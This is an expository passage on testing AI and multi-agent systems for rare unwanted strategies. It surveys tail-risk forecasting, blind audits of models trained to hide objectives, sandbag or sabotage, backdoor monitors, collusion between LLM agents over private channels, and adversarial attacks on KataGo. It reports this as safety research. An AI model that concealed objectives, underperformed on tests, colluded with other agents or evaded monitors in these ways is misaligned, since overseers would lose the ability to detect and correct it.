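Suppose the analyst sorts the 3,000 drone runs by joint maneuver and finds 12 maneuvers that occurred once each. The estimated chance that a further run involves a new maneuver is 12/3,000, or 0.4 percent. Over 10,000 missions, about 40 would involve a maneuver absent from the 3,000 runs. Most of these might be harmless, since the method counts every new maneuver, whether or not it does harm. *STADS* (2018) applies the same idea to software testing, where the estimate is an upper bound on the risk from an undiscovered error if no test has exposed one.

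The runs must be independent and drawn from the same distribution as later use, and the estimate can still be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with 95 percent confidence, the error for n runs is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln 80 / n). For 3,000 runs this is about 9 percentage points, so the true value could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10 percent under this guarantee. Reducing the bound to a tenth of a percentage point would take around 26 million runs. The bound covers the worst case, and the estimate is usually more accurate.

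The sorting must also keep unusual runs in their own categories. If the analyst files a bait run under "ordinary losses", it isn't counted as a new kind. Discarding small clusters, as *ExRole* does, removes every kind that occurred only once, so the estimate is zero whatever the team did.

Recent work adapts the method to AI systems. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) counts situations that the tests covered too thinly as well as those they missed entirely. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound that holds whenever the tester decides to stop. Ordinary bounds are valid only for a number of runs fixed in advance, but testers often decide how long to continue by looking at the results so far.

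### Forecasting from near misses

All these calculations count a run as clean even if the team almost used an unwanted strategy. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use these near misses. It studies language models, which answer partly at random, so the same query can produce many refusals and then a harmful answer. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that an answer to it shows the behavior in question. Of two queries that have produced only refusals, one may have an elicitation probability of one in a million and the other one in a billion, which makes the first riskier.

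The method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer queries. For a deployment of n queries, the score that one query in n exceeds is the forecast for the worst query.

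The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. One of them, the Gumbel, has an upper tail that is straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues give some reasons to expect the Gumbel here, but their main evidence is that it often fits.

Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the size of the exponent by a third. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460, for the top query in 10,000, and about 1 in 60 for the top query in 100,000. A developer who had seen no harmful answers in 1,000 queries would have reason to expect some later.

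To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested four Claude models, repeatedly splitting the queries into small evaluation sets and large simulated deployments. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute without sampling.

In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the predictions for the worst query were within one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of the true value. Across all sizes, the share was 72 percent. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This is an advantage because underestimates are the dangerous errors. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. Since 72 percent of the forecasts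 were off by less than one order, the other 28 percent must have been off by more than three on average.

Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous, because many small probabilities add up. Their largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the evaluation sets. Real deployments are often much larger, and forecasts for them rely on the line holding all the way from the evaluation size to the deployment size.

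### Why the test and deployment situations must match

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. The forecast needs this assumption because its line is based on ten test scores, which are evidence only about the kinds of query in the test set. If deployment includes a kind of query whose scores have a different tail, no one could tell from those ten scores.

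The main later test of the method shows how much this matters. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In the misuse experiments by Jones and colleagues, one model had written all the queries from standard instructions, which may have made them more alike than real users' prompts.

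A small test set can miss rare situations that come up in deployment, even when both draw their inputs from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum trained an agent to cross a grid, where about 0.15 percent of the layouts contained many traps. A test set of 96 layouts usually had none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 had about three. A tester also can't rely on test inputs being roughly like those in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two input distributions can be as similar as one likes, by two standard measures, and still differ by any amount in their worst cases once the deployment is large enough.

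OpenAI researchers have tried to match test situations to those in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, kept the beginning of each, and had the new model write the next response. In tests with GPT-5 models, the simulation correctly predicted trends in error rates 92 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Drone developers could similarly start simulations from situations recorded on earlier missions, provided there were earlier missions and the defenders haven't changed their tactics since. This makes the tests more realistic, but direct simulation still can't measure events that are rare enough, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box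 Language Models*.

### Using the method on agent teams

For a team, a starting situation would replace the query. The testers would simulate each situation many times, and the fraction of runs with baiting would be its elicitation probability. Schwarzer and Niekum's grid experiment is a step in this direction. To their knowledge, it was the first use of the method outside language models, but they tested only one agent and scored it by how far its result fell short of the best possible.

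The testers would need a program that recognizes baiting with very few false alarms. In the earlier example, 200 of 5,000 runs included an ordinary loss. A detector that misclassified even one in 20 of those losses as bait would give false alarms in 0.2 percent of all runs, making it hard to detect baiting with a true probability much below that.

They would also need to measure very small probabilities. With 500 repetitions of each situation, most elicitation probabilities below 1 in 500 would come out as zero, and the score for zero is minus infinity, so they could not fit a line to the scores. Researchers can largely avoid this problem with language models because they can compute the probability of a given sentence. That calculation is hard for a maneuver that twelve drones could carry out in countless ways.

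Importance sampling might help. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered versions, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. They could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, although 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer. Eshra and colleagues find inputs that produce moderately bad behavior, then search near those for worse behavior, and repeat this in stages. If, at each of four stages, one input in ten passes, the final behavior has a probability of 1 in 10,000. For the drones, each stage could be one drone flying deeper into the defenses while the others hold back.

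These methods all require testers to name the behavior beforehand. They can estimate how often a team uses bait, but they can't show whether it has another unwanted strategy that nobody has thought of.

Even for a known strategy, the forecast depends on whether the team's behavior changes gradually or abruptly near the trigger. If the drones become gradually more likely to use bait as the number of interceptors rises from eight to twelve, testers could use the highest scores in the test set to predict what happens at fifteen. But if the policies switch abruptly at thirteen, every situation with twelve or fewer has a score of minus infinity, so the testers have nothing to extrapolate from.

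## Experiments with strategies planted on purpose

Measuring a detection rate directly requires knowing which systems have an unwanted strategy and counting how often analysts find it. Nobody knows which ordinary teams have one, so a strategy that every analyst overlooks is never counted as a miss. Researchers therefore plant a strategy by training or instructing a system to do something unwanted, then give the system to analysts who don't know what the strategy is. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the same reason for using planted faults in language models, since the truth about naturally arising faults is often unknown.

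Such an experiment needs many cases. If analysts find the planted strategy in all n teams that have it, the lower 95 percent confidence bound d on their detection rate satisfies dⁿ = 0.05, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Finding it in 20 out of 20 teams supports a rate of at least 86 percent, and supporting a rate of at least 95 percent takes 59 out of 59. The experimenter also has to include teams without the strategy, because otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by raising an alarm every time.

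### Collusion in teams of language models

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) look for collusion in cooperative teams, meaning that some agents coordinate to steer the outcome away from the team's objective. In one of their three settings, agents play software engineers who divide up a list of tickets. They exchange messages for several rounds, and then each agent claims one ticket or none. The joint reward rises with the number and priority of the tickets claimed, and falls with the effort they take and with every duplicate claim. In the other two, agents schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings.

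Because the reward is an explicit formula, the researchers can work out the best possible result and measure how far the team fell short of it:

regret = joint reward of the best assignment − joint reward of the team's assignment

They also calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the colluders, so it is positive when the colluders missed out on less than the others did. A language model also reads the messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5. On 36 transcripts, its scores agreed with the human consensus about as well as an individual human rater's did.

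Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models in three conditions. In the first, they gave two agents a private channel and told them to maximize their own combined reward, in order to induce collusion. In the second, the two agents had the channel but no such instruction. In the control condition, all agents used one public channel.

With the instruction, the coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the judge's score rose by at least one point in 15. But models with a larger rise in one measure did not tend to have a larger rise in the other. Without the instruction, the advantage rose in 11 models and the judge's score rose by at least one point in only two. Any increase above zero counted as a rise in advantage, and chance alone would produce one in about half of the models, so these results are weak evidence that models colluded in their actions while their messages looked innocent.

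The researchers' own significance tests support the opposite conclusion. Adding a private channel raised the judge's score, which reflects what the agents wrote, by 0.51 points on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The advantage, which reflects what they did, rose by 0.31 on average, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. A longer test of one model, GPT-4.1-mini, did find a gain on the measure of actions, but the researchers had picked that model because its earlier result was high.

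Nakamura and colleagues call the mismatch "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude and then often choose ordinary actions. Colluding agents running on the model Kimi K2 gained little even when they could act first and had better choices available. If a team received the instruction but never carried it out, an analyst who finds nothing in its actions has not missed anything. Before counting misses, an experimenter therefore needs to confirm that the team carried out the strategy.

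A team's total score may not reveal successful collusion. In the hospital setting, the researchers told some coalitions that included the agent controlling shared supplies to benefit themselves without visibly harming the overall result. Overall regret stayed about as low as in honest teams, although the colluders usually came out ahead. The coalition advantage can reveal such collusion, but only if the auditor knows which agents to compare, as Nakamura and colleagues assume. An auditor who instead tested all 66 pairs in an honest team of twelve, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag about three of them.

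Regret also does not help against an unwanted strategy that the reward favors, such as the search drones' use of bait, because a team that uses bait scores better on this measure than one that does not.

### Blind audits of single models

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues set the pattern for later blind audits, using one language model instead of a team of agents. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of auditors then investigated it without knowing the objective. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. The successful teams could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only query it.

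That result suggests that auditors with only behavioral access are at a disadvantage, but it is based on one team's failure. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a detection rate from 19 to 99 percent. Because all four teams examined the same model, the result also provides little evidence about other hidden objectives.

*AuditBench* is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. Another language model investigated each of them 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses about the planted behavior at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

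Using conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The most useful addition was a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58 percent while still relying only on the target's behavior. Tools that read the target's internal activity did less well, and on the targets that were hardest to audit they lowered the success rate by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy tools could send the auditor after false leads.

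In one strategy with a trigger, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this by talking to the target. A different behavioral tool made the target write the user's side of the conversation. The target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

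How often the auditor found the same 14 behaviors depended strongly on how the researchers had planted them. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, trained on documents describing the behavior, and in 22.2 percent on the hardest group, trained on examples and given stronger training in concealment. If the chance of an unwanted behavior were 10 percent beforehand, finding nothing would lower it to 5.1 percent at the higher detection rate and 8.0 percent at the lower one. Even these detection rates may overstate the auditor's ability, because it knew that every model had something to find.

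Auditors face a harder problem when some of the models are harmless. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The other three were harmless, though two had distracting habits, such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing the models' internals, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they were confident was fit to deploy, Cedar, was one of the two underperformers.

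In a second phase, the auditors could also retrain the models. They identified Cedar as an underperformer because its scores jumped after it trained on a single correct answer. But they now missed the other underperformer and still suspected two harmless models, so they classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models (including five from a trial round) and one group of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. The experiment does show that auditors can search seriously and still clear a model that is underperforming.

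Auditors did far better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026). Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and a human auditor used its output to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so this test was easier than Cedar.

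The agent alone exposed only one of the three. It had flagged sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two but left those findings out of its overall report. Its average scores barely changed, because averaging hid the evidence, as it did with the drones' bait tracks. The human found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

### A monitor for trained controllers

For small trained controllers, the nearest equivalent is a monitor for backdoors, which are behaviors that someone plants during training and that appear only when a trigger is present. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor the probability that a policy gives to each action it could take. At every step they compute a drift score:

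drift = ½ × the sum over actions k of ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Here pₖ is the current probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are its average and standard deviation in clean runs. When there are several agents, the monitor scores each one, combines the scores, and raises an alarm if the result is unusually high compared with clean runs.

In three simulated contests between opposing agents, the monitor detected 88 to 92 percent of the runs in which a trigger appeared, with false alarms in 1 percent of clean runs. A version that did not account for how abruptly the drift changed detected only 45 to 52 percent. Yu and colleagues also tested cooperative teams, but for these they report detection curves and win rates, not a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. One team won 99 percent of ordinary games but only 22 percent of games in which the planted trigger appeared. When the monitor replaced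 some suspicious actions, the team won 97 percent of the triggered games, so the monitor probably detected most of the failures in time.

A monitor this accurate would be very useful to the drones' analyst. Suppose it flagged 90 percent of bait runs and 1 percent of the others. Among 5,000 recordings with ten cases of bait, it would raise about nine correct alarms and 50 false ones, and the analyst could easily watch those 59 recordings.

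The monitor needs clean runs as a baseline. A researcher who plants a backdoor can get them by training a policy without one, but drones that learned to bait by themselves have no clean version. If the analyst used the drones' own earlier runs and those included baiting, the monitor would treat baiting as normal. If those runs all had eight interceptors, the monitor might raise an alarm whenever fifteen appeared, whatever the drones did. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents may require a new baseline. They also argue that a backdoor shifts the action probabilities slightly even without its trigger, but their detection figures of 88 to 92 percent come from runs with the trigger present, so they don't measure how often the monitor would detect that shift.

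### Planted and natural strategies

A detection rate measured on planted strategies applies to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. There is evidence that planted strategies can be easier or harder to find than natural ones, nearly all of it from studies of language models.

Planted behaviors can be too easy to find because researchers usually install them with a short burst of extra training on one narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this training leaves marks on a model's internal activity. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 models with seven training methods. When they mixed the planted material into a normal stage of training, which is more realistic, the behavior was often harder to read from the model's internals. Detection rates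 for tools that look inside a model are therefore probably too high if they come from behaviors planted through narrow training.

Extra training can also damage a model in ways that hide the planted behavior. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes models that had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, which left an auditor with less evidence. In a set of 19 models with planted behaviors, one tool that examines a model's internals recovered the behavior better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Taylor and colleagues also point out that the underperforming models they built to fool auditors may be harder to catch than models that learn to underperform by accident.

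The planted behavior may also differ in kind from the strategy it stands in for. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that training a model to lie more often may give it a simple reflex instead of a deceptive strategy. When drones learn to use bait, their choice depends on where the interceptors are and what eleven teammates do next. A script that sends one drone into the defenses would copy the visible maneuver but not the conditions under which a trained team chooses it.

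An analyst who works from recordings relies less on traces inside the network than on how often a strategy occurs and how odd it looks. The experimenter controls both when planting a strategy. In *AuditBench*, the auditor reliably found flattery through conversation because the models flattered users in ordinary replies. The auditor's average success rate would have been higher if the list had included more behaviors that appear in ordinary replies.

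Experimenters can also plant only strategies they have thought of, and nobody would have planted box surfing before the hide-and-seek agents discovered it. Some detection methods have the same limitation. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) needs examples of an unwanted behavior before it can search for it, and its rates of misses and false alarms are still unknown.

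A better experiment for agent teams would let training produce the strategy. Researchers could train many drone teams on the original reward, and others with an extra deduction for flying a drone straight into the defenses. The deduction would have to exceed the 70 points that bait gains under the original reward. The researchers would then test every team privately against fifteen interceptors to confirm which ones use bait. They would give analysts recordings from a realistic mix of situations without saying what to look for. If the analysts found bait in every one of 59 baiting teams and raised few false alarms about the rest, that would support a detection rate of 95 percent for bait in recordings of that kind.

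## Experiments that search for failures

In the proposed experiment with baiting drone teams, the researchers know the trigger, so they know to test against fifteen interceptors. Ordinary testers have to search for the trigger. They can spread their tests over the possible situations or use each result to choose the next test.

### Covering combinations of conditions

A team's scenario coverage depends on what the testers count. If they describe each situation by ten factors, such as the number of interceptors, visibility and battery charge, and give each factor five levels, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. A simulator that finished one run per second would need 113 days to try them all.

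Pairwise testing requires only that, for any two factors, every pair of levels occurs together in at least one test. Two factors with five levels each have 25 such pairs, and a test can contain only one of them, so the testers need at least 25 tests. They may not need many more, because each test also covers one pair for each of the other 44 combinations of two of the ten factors. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) shows that 25 tests are enough for six five-level factors and gives a set of 38 tests that covers twelve. Ignoring two of the twelve leaves a valid set for ten, so the minimum for ten factors is between 25 and 38.

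If two conditions are enough to trigger a strategy, at least one of the 38 tests will meet both, whereas 38 random combinations would miss a given pair about 21 percent of the time. But suppose the drones use bait only when interceptors outnumber them, batteries are low, visibility is poor and the search area is narrow. Those four factors have 5^4 = 625 combinations of levels, and 38 tests can cover at most 6 percent of them. A random set of 38 tests would do about as well. Covering every combination of levels for any four factors takes at least 625 tests, and the set that Colbourn and colleagues report for just seven factors has 910.

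*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the U.S. standards institute NIST, gives some reason for optimism because most of the software failures that NIST studied depended on one or two factors, and nearly all on six or fewer. NIST therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, though it acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. The evidence comes from conventional programs, in which programmers write the conditions explicitly. A neural network combines all its inputs at once, so the same pattern may not hold for learned policies.

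Testers can at least report how much they left untested. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* recommends measuring the share of pairs, triples and larger combinations that a test set covers, since nobody has shown that the system works correctly on the rest. The 38 drone tests would cover all pairs, at most 30 percent of triples and at most 6 percent of combinations of four.

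These percentages also depend on which levels the testers choose. If the five levels for interceptors are 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, the testers could run all 9,765,625 combinations and never see the twelve drones outnumbered.

### Training an opponent against KataGo

The most thorough public search for a hidden weakness in a trained agent concerns KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). An early version had beaten ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Many professionals and enthusiasts had also used KataGo since 2019 to practice and analyze games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weaknesses the attack exposed.

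The researchers trained an opponent, which they call an adversary, as follows:

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query this network but has no access to the numbers inside it.
3. It learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
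4. It first faces an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, the researchers switch to stronger versions and then let KataGo search further ahead.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. This worked in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. After the researchers prohibited such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

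The researchers repeated the training against this repaired version and got a different attack. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one step of the search). At that setting, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

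The adversary loses to amateur Go players but beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges rings of stones. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the adversary captures the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90 percent of games without a computer's help against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

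### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games with a slightly different ring attack.

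Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. The first defense alternated between training an adversary and repairing the player, for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type had caused the weakness. The table's figure for the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits comes from the project's summary, *Beyond the Board* (2024).

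| Defense | Games won by older adversaries | Games won by newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 0 of 50 | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| More ring positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A few percent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Different type of network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

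The developers also added positions from the newer attacks, but another ring attack won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched further.

The repairs made successful attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. Each defense failed only when someone trained a new adversary against it. People find the variants of the ring attack about equally easy to handle, but the networks did not reliably apply what they learned from one variant to the next.

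### What a strong record is evidence of

KataGo's record was good evidence that it would beat opponents who tried to play well, but very weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent looking for its mistakes, presumably because good play seldom leads to the positions KataGo misjudges.

The May 2023 test shows that a null result can be misleading. By the rule of three, no losses in 50 games would limit KataGo's loss rate to about 6 percent, but only against that adversary. After further training, the adversary won 47 percent of games, even though KataGo searched 128 times as much as in the earlier test.

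These experiments concern a single player whose opponent makes half the moves, so they don't show how many agent teams have comparable weaknesses. KataGo also failed by losing, which, unlike baiting, anyone can recognize from the score. But a good record can mislead observers about a team as well as a single player. A drone team could have a spotless record against defenders who never changed their tactics, and that record wouldn't show how the team would behave against defenders who adapt.

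### Looking for disagreement between agents

Gross and colleagues developed a way to choose tests for teams whose agents learn Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward from taking each possible action. The method compares these estimates between agents. Agents that share a reward should estimate roughly the same total for their best actions. If one agent's estimate is 100 points and its teammate's is only 20, at least one estimate is badly wrong, and the two agents may fail to coordinate.

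The method takes each agent's highest Q-value in a starting state and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

D = the sum over all pairs of agents of |highest Q-value of one − highest Q-value of the other|

In the example, D = |100 − 20| = 80. The testers measure D in 25 ordinary runs and set a threshold that about 10 percent of starting states should exceed. A state whose D is above the threshold has a Q-value gap. They then run only the tests that start with a gap, which saves time because calculating D doesn't require a simulation.

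Gross and colleagues searched for failures in four simulated environments. In Simple Spread, two to six agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, an agent that cannot move directs another to the right landmark. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins under time pressure, and in Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals it. They counted a run as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5 percent in random testing.

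The method worked best in Speaker Listener with separately trained agents. Random tests failed 5 percent of the time, and selecting random tests by their gap raised the failure rate to 11.4 percent. A genetic search, which repeatedly recombines and alters the starting states that produced the worst results, reached 10.8 percent alone and 22.7 percent with gap selection. The combined method found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000.

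Results elsewhere were mixed. Across all 16 configurations, counting each team size and both ways of training separately, gap selection raised the failure rate of random testing in 12 and of genetic search in only eight. In Simple Spread with three agents that shared a network, it cut the failure rate of genetic search from 20.7 to 5.9 percent. In Knight Wizard Zombies it made no practical difference.

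One reason is that the method examines only starting states. Gross and colleagues recorded 291 failures by a pair of separately trained agents in Simple Spread. A gap was present at the start in only 22 percent of these runs, appeared later in 59 percent, and never appeared in 18 percent. For the knight and wizard with a shared network, no gap ever appeared in 85 percent of failures, so monitoring D continuously would also have missed them.

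MASTest, a method by Ma and colleagues, doesn't have this restriction. As Gross and colleagues describe it, MASTest alters agents' actions, runs the tests, and compares the resulting trajectories to build a varied set of failures. It measures variety both for individual agents and for the team as a whole. However, testers must run and analyze an episode before they know whether it was worth running.

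Neither a gap between the drones' reward predictions nor a low reward is a good sign of baiting. Twelve drones that have all learned to use bait may predict nearly the same reward. Bait also raises their score, so a search for low scores would tend to miss the runs in which they use it. Gross and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a reward-based test misses unsafe behavior that the reward barely penalizes.

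### Different searches find different failures

Fuzzing automatically generates many test inputs, often by altering earlier ones. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing on three single-agent tasks: driving a weak car up a hill, walking on two legs, and driving in simulated traffic. The researchers gave each method 12 hours per task and repeated every experiment five times. They left out MASTest because it relies on features specific to teams.

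A crash meant falling over, colliding or failing to reach the goal in time. To exclude impossible tests, the researchers counted a crash only if a separately trained agent succeeded in the same situation.

On the walking task, a method called MDPFuzz found 11,945 distinct crashes on average, and random testing came second with 8,026. Another method, SeqDivFuzz, found only 97. Random testing did well on the two simpler tasks because it spends no time deciding what to try. It came fourth on the traffic task, which has a much larger range of possible situations.

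In traffic, MDPFuzz found the most crashes, 291, but an algorithm sorted their trajectories into just two groups. A method that generates tests with a diffusion model (the type of network behind many image generators) found fewer crashes, 188, but they were more varied, falling into about ten groups. The starting conditions that led to crashes also overlapped very little between methods. Kang and colleagues conclude that no single method covers all the blind spots and that testers should combine several.

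Low overlap between the failures that different methods find also suggests that many remain undiscovered. If two independent searches each find 100 failures and share only five, a standard estimate of the total is 100 × 100 / 5 = 2,000. Fuzzing methods aren't independent samples, and this estimate will be too high if each method favors a different kind of situation. Still, if one method finds no failures, a tester has little reason to expect that the others will find none.

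### Coverage in teams of language models

Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, apply fuzzing to teams of language models. Their system uses a language model to read a team's source code and list what the agents should do. It then calculates two kinds of coverage:

- Intra-agent coverage is the share of listed behaviors by individual agents that occurred in the tests.
- Inter-agent coverage is the share of permitted sequences of agents that occurred.

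One of the teams makes short videos. A script writer goes first, a voice actor and a graphic designer work from the script, and a director assembles the result. The voice actor and the designer can work in either order, so there are two permitted sequences if the agents can choose and one if the order is fixed.

FLARE varies the starting order, the underlying model and the randomness of the model's answers, and favors changes that increase coverage. Language models then compare the logs with the specification and report violations. Across 16 applications, FLARE reached 96.9 percent inter-agent and 91.1 percent intra-agent coverage. It reported five software crashes and 56 failures in the teams' behavior, such as skipped tools and conversations that never ended.

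An older fuzzing tool reached nearly the same intra-agent coverage, 90.1 percent, but reported only six crashes and none of the behavioral failures, which it had no way to recognize. When Hui and colleagues replaced the language model inside FLARE, the number of behavioral failures reported rose from 56 to 67, although inter-agent coverage fell to 90.6 percent. The number of failures reported therefore depends partly on the model used to judge the logs.

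High coverage also refers only to the behaviors on FLARE's list, which includes the agents' assigned tasks and three general faults (silence, endless loops and drifting off the task). If two agents secretly favored each other while completing their tasks in a permitted order, their favoritism would not add an entry to the list. The testers couldn't start from such a list for drones, because a trained network has no source code that sets out its tasks.

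### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that a strategy is absent than the same number of random runs if the search was more likely to bring out the strategy. Suppose the trigger for bait appears in one in 1,000 random runs, and the analyst always recognizes bait. If the team uses bait, a hundred random runs have a 9.5 percent chance of exposing it. A hundred search runs, each 20 times as likely to contain the trigger, have an 87 percent chance. If the probability that the team uses bait was initially 10 percent, finding nothing lowers it to 9.1 percent after the random runs or 1.5 percent after the search.

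It is hard to know whether the factor is 20, because testers can measure it only on failures they already know about, and it varies. In the experiments by Gross and colleagues, a random test selected by its gap was over twice as likely to fail as an unselected one in Speaker Listener, but only about 0.7 times as likely in Simple Spread with three agents and a shared network. In that Simple Spread setting, a search that found no failures would be weaker evidence than ordinary random testing. Such a search also does not put an upper limit on how often a strategy will occur in use, so testers need some random runs as well.

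The KataGo experiments show that the result of a search depends heavily on the searcher. Wang and colleagues tried several simple hand-written attacks, and none worked well against the version with the repaired passing rule. A tester who stopped there would have missed the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary against the player produced by their nine rounds of repair, and its win rate leveled off at 4 percent at 4,096 visits. Another adversary won 42 percent of games against the same player at 65,536 visits. A report of a failed search is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the searcher's method, computing power and access.

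Even a powerful search needs a failure criterion that detects the unwanted strategy. To find the bait strategy, the testers could score each run by how many interceptors turn toward a drone that is then lost. A genetic search would probably move toward situations with more interceptors and, if the simulator allowed more than twelve, soon find the strategy. If nobody suspected the strategy, the testers could instead search for runs unlike any earlier ones, but someone would have to watch those runs and recognize what the team was doing.

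## Experiments that change the number of agents

Even thorough tests for failures in the twelve search drones cover only a team of that size. If the operators later fly 40, each drone would run the same network but with more teammates around it, so its observations could differ from any in the tests. Researchers have changed the number of agents in several kinds of team, with effects ranging from almost none to a complete reversal of the group's behavior.

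### The naming game

The most systematic of these studies uses a very simple task. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, set up populations of language-model agents that play the naming game, which works as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses one of two words, such as "short" or "tall".
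3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent keeps a record of its last five interactions, and the program picks the next pair.

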